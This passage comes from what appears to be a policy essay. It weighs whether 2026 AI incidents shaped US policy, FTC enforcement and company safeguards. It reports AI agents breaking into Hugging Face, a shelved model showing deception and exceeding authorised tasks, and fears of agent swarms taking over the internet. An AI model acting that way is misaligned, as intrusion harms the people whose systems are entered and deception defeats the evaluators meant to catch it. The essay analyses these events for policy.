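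The other was the accord of 29 September, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a four-point plan that focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The commitments are voluntary and "morally binding", so a company that breaks them faces embarrassment. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On the same day, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", though this change can't be attributed to any incident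 (The White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*).

The accord passes the timing test, but the immediate pressure came from the companies' leaders. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that the industry needed to slow down. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the post. Trump then met AI executives and signed the accord with them. So the attack may have influenced the White House indirectly, by changing what executives asked for.

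Because the executives' lobbying was partly a result of the attack, it is hard to treat as a competing explanation. Most likely, the attack helped put safety on the president's schedule, while competition with China and a dislike of regulation determined what the meeting produced. The accord is voluntary, much as the June framework nominally was, so there is little sign that the attack changed the form of American policy.

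### Ferguson's answer to "rogue"

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. In September, he warned companies that the people who operate "rogue" AI are responsible for it, according to Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*. Brinsa describes this as a refusal to treat agents as independent actors. On that view, a company could not defend itself by saying that its agent had decided on its own.

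The warning matters because the FTC can act on it without a new law. Its statute forbids unfair practices, which are roughly those that cause consumers substantial injury they could not reasonably have avoided, and whose benefits don't outweigh that injury. The harm doesn't have to be intended. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, concludes that consumer protection liability extends to what autonomous agents do, while criminal hacking laws may not. Australia's proposed offence would fill that gap in criminal law.

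The warning's timing and its use of "rogue" suggest that the incidents prompted it. They might also explain why Ferguson appears to have changed his mind. Two years earlier, as an ordinary commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. He objected to punishing a developer for the possibility that other people would use a general tool to deceive.

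The two positions can be reconciled. With Rytr, a customer would have had to write and post the fake review, whereas no customer stood between the company and the harm when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Ferguson could have held the same principle all along, with the incidents giving him an occasion to apply it to agents. His warning only states how he reads the law, and its effect will depend on whether the FTC brings a case and wins it.

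Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Ferguson doubts the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules while also seeking exemptions from competition law so that they can agree on limits to development. That suspicion is natural for a competition regulator. But the companies are still in a difficult position, because the White House tells them to stop by themselves and competition law may prevent them from coordinating a halt.

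### When companies slow themselves down

Company decisions deserve the same scepticism as government ones, but OpenAI's new safeguards pass all three tests. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced the 30-minute rule for alarms and cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation. Both changes address specific failures in that case, and it is hard to think of a better explanation for them than the attack.

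It is less clear whether the attack influenced OpenAI's decision to shelve a model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Bad enough test results should have stopped the release even without the attack. The attack may still have made OpenAI stricter about a result that it might have tolerated in the spring. OpenAI has since said that tougher requirements are slowing its releases, but outsiders would need to see how it treated similar results before July to know whether the attack changed its decision. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the delay to OpenAI's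 products was short.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted this, so the delay fails the citation test. Yet he had written in September that the Hugging Face attack had shown that the industry needed to slow down. The two statements are compatible if he meant that no new incident had set off this particular delay. The attack could have changed his general view without leading directly to the November decision.

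Amodei also has an obvious reason to stress that nothing went wrong, since a delay after an undisclosed accident would alarm customers and regulators, but having that motive is not evidence of an accident. Most likely, the summer's incidents were part of the context for the decision, and no specific one triggered it.

A pause in training can be a sincere response to danger and still do little to delay it. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated that the six-week pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues.

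### Volcanoes and food shortages

If incidents do influence governments, even a little, they may steer them towards the wrong problems. Eisensee and Strömberg found that a food shortage has to kill about 40,000 people to have the same chance of news coverage as a volcano that kills one. Volcanoes make better television, so if relief follows coverage, it will tend to go to the wrong places.

AI agents that act by themselves are dramatic, so they get more attention than ordinary criminals who use AI. Passive loss of control is also unlikely to lead to a hearing. At the Senate hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos described a human attacker who used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI system pointed the attacker to the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility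 had changed its default passwords. Gaudette told senators that many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money even to monitor their own networks. Better basic security at these utilities would be more useful than a kill switch for AI.

The counterargument is that some risks remain neglected until an event exposes them. Before September, Australia's government had plenty of advice about AI and cybersecurity, but no good procedure for handling a message to a public inbox in which a foreign company admitted that its software had broken in. PM&C's review says that the incident mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about the country's preparedness, and calls it a "valuable, galvanising opportunity". Senator Andy Kim said at the American hearing that policymakers don't know how many such incidents there are because companies may never report them. Without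 those reports, a government can't give the risk the right priority.

Both arguments are sound, and which one applies depends on the remedy. Requiring companies to report incidents, or advising them to replace old software and take unnecessary systems off the internet, would be worthwhile even if the next intruder is a human criminal. A law written around the one dramatic feature of one attack is much riskier. Australia has reacted fairly sensibly so far, since most of what the review recommends would also help against ordinary hackers. Mandatory reporting would show where the risks are better than newspaper coverage does, but it would be just as likely to miss passive loss of control.
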